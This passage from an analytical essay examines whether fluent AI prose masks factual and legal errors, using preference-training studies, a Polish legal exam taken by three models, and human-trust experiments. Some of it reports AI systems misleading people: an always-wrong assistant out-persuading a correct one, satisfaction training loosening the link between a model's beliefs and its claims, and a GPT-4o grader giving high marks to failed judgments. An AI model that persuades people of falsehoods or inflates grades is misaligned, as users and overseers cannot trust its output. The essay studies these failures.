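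The experiment shows that training pairs can teach a model to drop correct facts if they don't separate style from accuracy. "Style" here means the format of the prepared answers, not necessarily better prose. The corrected method improved accuracy, so the loss came from the design of the training, not from a general conflict between writing well and being right.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) separates fluency from accuracy in another way. A model rewrites a correct answer to contain two or three factual errors, with instructions to keep it fluent, confident and plausible. Because both versions are well written, comparing them gives little reason to favour good prose.

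Changing the tone of an answer has no consistent effect on its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. When the researchers carefully checked the answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the cautious ones, partly because those were shorter and made fewer claims. Answers in more complex language also contained fewer errors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if polish generally reduced accuracy.

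*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that fluency and accuracy fell together when models wrote prose from supplied facts that contradicted real-world knowledge. Compared with true facts, false ones lowered faithfulness to the data by 0.049 points and fluency by 0.071 on a five-point scale. Both effects are tiny, but a model that favored fluency over accuracy should have lost more faithfulness than fluency.

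### An exam with good marks for style and none for legal provisions

The clearest legal example of good writing with bad law comes from Poland. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about government contracts, must pass a multiple-choice test and then write a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. The models could search legislation commentary and earlier rulings, while human candidates had to rely on what they knew. The official examiners graded the judgments.

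| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Logic | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Style and language | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 30 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50, and serious errors would have disqualified all three judgments in any case. Claude cited articles that don't exist and misread others. GPT-4.1 confused a bidder's offer with the supporting documents, which created a legal problem that wasn't in the case. It also quoted earlier rulings that had little to do with the dispute. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments looked legally valid at first glance, even to the examiners. One comment on GPT-4.1 was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

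Their praise of the models' style is stronger than the marks support. Seven out of ten is good but not exceptional, and the examiners found the legal terminology imprecise and the reasoning hard to follow. Some details of the grading are doubtful too. The examiners reportedly faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator where the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several where it needed one.

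GPT-4.1 outscored Claude entirely on form. It earned eight more points for constructing the judgment, but scored 12 out of 70 on provisions, facts and logic combined, against Claude's 13. A model can evidently learn the form of a judgment without learning how to decide the case.

This shows that a model can do well on style and badly on substance, but not that good style harms substance. A student who writes well but hasn't studied will also get good marks for style and bad ones for law, but the good writing doesn't cause the bad marks. Form may be easier to learn than substance, since thousands of judgments share the same structure while each depends on its own provisions and facts. If good style harmed substance, the model with the worst style should have been the best on substance. Bielik was the worst at both, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

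To show that style causes the errors, Karp and colleagues would have had to vary the style while keeping the model, case and search results the same. They could have asked the model for polished judgments in one group of answers and rough notes of equal length in another. If examiners who didn't know which instructions the model had received found fewer wrong provisions in the notes, the demand for polish would be a likely cause.

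The team also gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct analysis and asked it to grade the same judgments. It gave Bielik 85 points, GPT-4.1 88 and Claude 90. It gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the examiners had given zero. Its style marks were close to the examiners' except for Bielik. A developer who used GPT-4o's scores as a training reward could therefore barely tell a bad judgment from a much worse one.

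### Whether polished errors fool readers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied the factual accuracy, grammar and length of answers separately. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, corrected the answers by hand where necessary, and asked people to choose the better answer in each pair. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, in which a higher number means that people preferred the answer more often.

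| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but with grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

By the Elo formula, crowdworkers would choose the correct long answer over the one with major errors about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The experts, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, would do so about 83% of the time. Crowdworkers penalized bad grammar and false content about equally, and penalized a short correct answer more than either. The experts clearly marked down false content, though they judged only 200 pairs and the questions didn't require specialist knowledge.

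An assertive tone also makes errors harder to notice. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers' check found fewer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded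 them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

A full conversation was much more persuasive than a bare claim about which answer was correct. Explaining an answer therefore made it more persuasive even when it was false. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth helped only when people were already very confident in their position.

Legal work often lacks the feedback that protected people in this experiment. A lawyer who relies on a misread case may learn of the mistake months later, when an opponent or a judge finds it, or never. Even with feedback on each item and cash for correct answers, people still deferred to faulty AI, though less, in an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School, according to Scientific American.

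Evidence from law is more limited. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) showed lay people legal advice written by lawyers and by a language model. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. But the lawyers had to write a one-paragraph summary, which they rarely do in practice, and they tended to hedge. The study measured willingness to act, not whether people could spot wrong advice.

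Lawyers say that subtle errors are harder to catch than invented cases. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking a commercial legal tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool answered that the courts were split and cited a case for the conditions under which a court would allow the defence, but the case didn't support that claim.

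Encountering fabricated citations may make people more careful. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. These are self-reports, and students who already check carefully are more likely to notice fabrications.

The claim that fluent prose hides errors is the best supported of the four, though most of the evidence comes from experiments outside law. Researchers could test it directly by giving lawyers polished and clumsy versions of the same misstated holding, with the opinion available, and recording how often they open the opinion for each version.

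### The "bullshit" account

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to avoid it. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT. As Liang and colleagues summarise their distinction, "soft" bullshit is indifferent to truth, and "hard" bullshit is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives.

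The soft version is easier to defend, because it doesn't require a model to have intentions or to be wrong often. It holds that the same process produces correct citations and false ones, without having to check either. On this view, "hallucination" is misleading, since it suggests that a system which normally perceives the truth has briefly malfunctioned. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, training for user satisfaction weakened the link between the model's apparent beliefs and its claims, which gives this account some support.

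One reply is that indifference is an attitude, and a model may have no attitudes. *AI Narrative Breakdown* agrees that truth plays no role, but holds that a language model cannot strictly make mistakes, let alone lie. It adds that the organisations deploying the model have interests and may know the truth. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. *The Polite Liar* (2025) focuses on manners rather than indifference, and describes a model as sounding sincere without being constrained by truth.

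A more practical reply is that indifference to truth doesn't make a source unreliable. A kitchen thermometer has no concern for truth, but its readings are good evidence because its makers built it to respond to heat. A lawyer needs to know how strongly a model's output responds to the law, and this varies. Models are more accurate about famous cases than obscure ones, and they detect a reversed outcome more often than a misattributed dissent. The bullshit account applies equally to all these outputs, so it can't explain the differences or show which remedy would help.

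The account is useful as a warning that a confident tone in a generated memo is much weaker evidence of accuracy than the same tone from a careful colleague, who would normally sound less sure if she hadn't read the case.

### Finding the cause by changing the task

Several causes can produce the same wrong sentence. Suppose a model writes that a dealer who accepts a gun as payment for drugs "uses" it under the federal firearms statute, contrary to *Watson*. The model may lack information about *Watson*, or it may have guessed, misread the opinion, or failed to apply it to the facts. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one condition at a time and seeing whether the error disappears.

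| Possible cause | Change to make | Sign that it was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Supply the opinion in *Watson* | The error disappears |
| Rewards for guessing | State a penalty for wrong answers and accept "I don't know" | The model abstains |
| Failed reading | Supply only the decisive passage instead of the whole opinion | The error disappears only with the passage |
| Failed multi-step reasoning | Allow more reasoning or supply the intermediate conclusions | The error disappears with the same text |
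| Demand for polished prose | Ask for rough notes of the same length | The error disappears in the notes |
| Unsettled law | Ask several lawyers independently | The lawyers disagree too |

*Watson* settled this question, so the last row would matter for other cases. For example, one issue in John and colleagues' test was whether a 2018 amendment applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, then recalled that judgment in 2024. A model would be wrong to give a firm answer either way, and extra text or reasoning will not produce a settled rule.

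The tester has to run each version many times, because answers vary. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) shows why the test also needs a control. The researchers took answers in which an early factual error was followed by others and replaced the first error with the correct fact. The share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different false fact reduced later errors about as much, so the drop doesn't prove that the original false fact caused them. For the *Watson* question, a tester should therefore also supply an irrelevant opinion of similar length. If that removes the error too, the improvement didn't come from the content of *Watson*.

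Earlier studies have run parts of this test. Giving models the amended German statutes corrected many outcomes, which suggests that missing knowledge caused those errors. Reasoning helped Qwen3 distinguish cases but did little for most models that had to choose between old and new Chinese law. Demir's retraining changed how readily a small model abstains, but it doesn't show how many errors a stated penalty would prevent.

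The Polish exam also shows that supplying sources has mixed results. On 249 multiple-choice questions from earlier years, the most advanced search system tested raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 77.9% to 88.4%. On the 50 questions in the 2025 exam, the gain was only from 72% to 74%, a difference of one question. A simpler search lowered Claude's accuracy on the 2025 questions from 64% to as low as 54%. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because all three models got no marks for legal provisions in the written judgment even though they had search available.

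None of these changes made the prose worse, yet several removed many errors, so a preference for fluency isn't needed to explain those errors. It also can't explain why models wrongly apply newer law in some cases and older law in others, because either answer can be equally well written. Models in the Chinese study usually applied the new Code where older law governed, while Meta AI in the Indian test often applied the old rule where the amended one governed.

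Some people use "fluency" more broadly, to mean any continuation to which a model assigns high probability. By that definition every error is fluent, even a clumsily worded one, so the explanation could never be shown to be false.

### Lawyers and other fields

Human lawyers also misstate the law in good prose. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025) reports that AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy on legal research questions, compared with 71% for lawyers. Specialised legal AI also scored higher than the lawyers on authoritativeness, at 76% to 68%. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, by nine points on average, especially where the answer depended on context or on several jurisdictions.

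These scores don't show how often lawyers misquote an opinion or cite it for something it doesn't say, and there seems to be no good measurement of either. Liu and colleagues found errors in briefs from before ChatGPT, but they looked only where GPT-5 had flagged a problem, so their findings don't give an error rate. Without a human baseline for the same task, we can't tell whether AI systems misread precedents more often than lawyers do.

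The gap between form and content also appears outside Poland. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) found that Claude 3 often matched or exceeded human experts in drafting, but that models were clearly weak at tasks that needed specific legal knowledge and factual precision. The human experts were generally reliable and precise.

Models make similar errors in other fields, but the mix of stable and random errors varies. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reworded test questions to separate stable errors, which a model repeated every time, from random ones, which it made only some of the time. On TruthfulQA, most errors were stable, as one would expect if models had learned common misconceptions. On Med-HALT, a medical test, many more were random, which suggests guessing. A test based on Wikipedia fell in between. Legal errors include both kinds.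 Models often repeat the same false holding when asked twice, but they also give inconsistent answers about who should win an appeal.

AI systems therefore tend to write well while getting facts wrong across subjects. Law adds difficulties because a legal statement can be true in one state and false in another, or stop being true when a court overrules a case.
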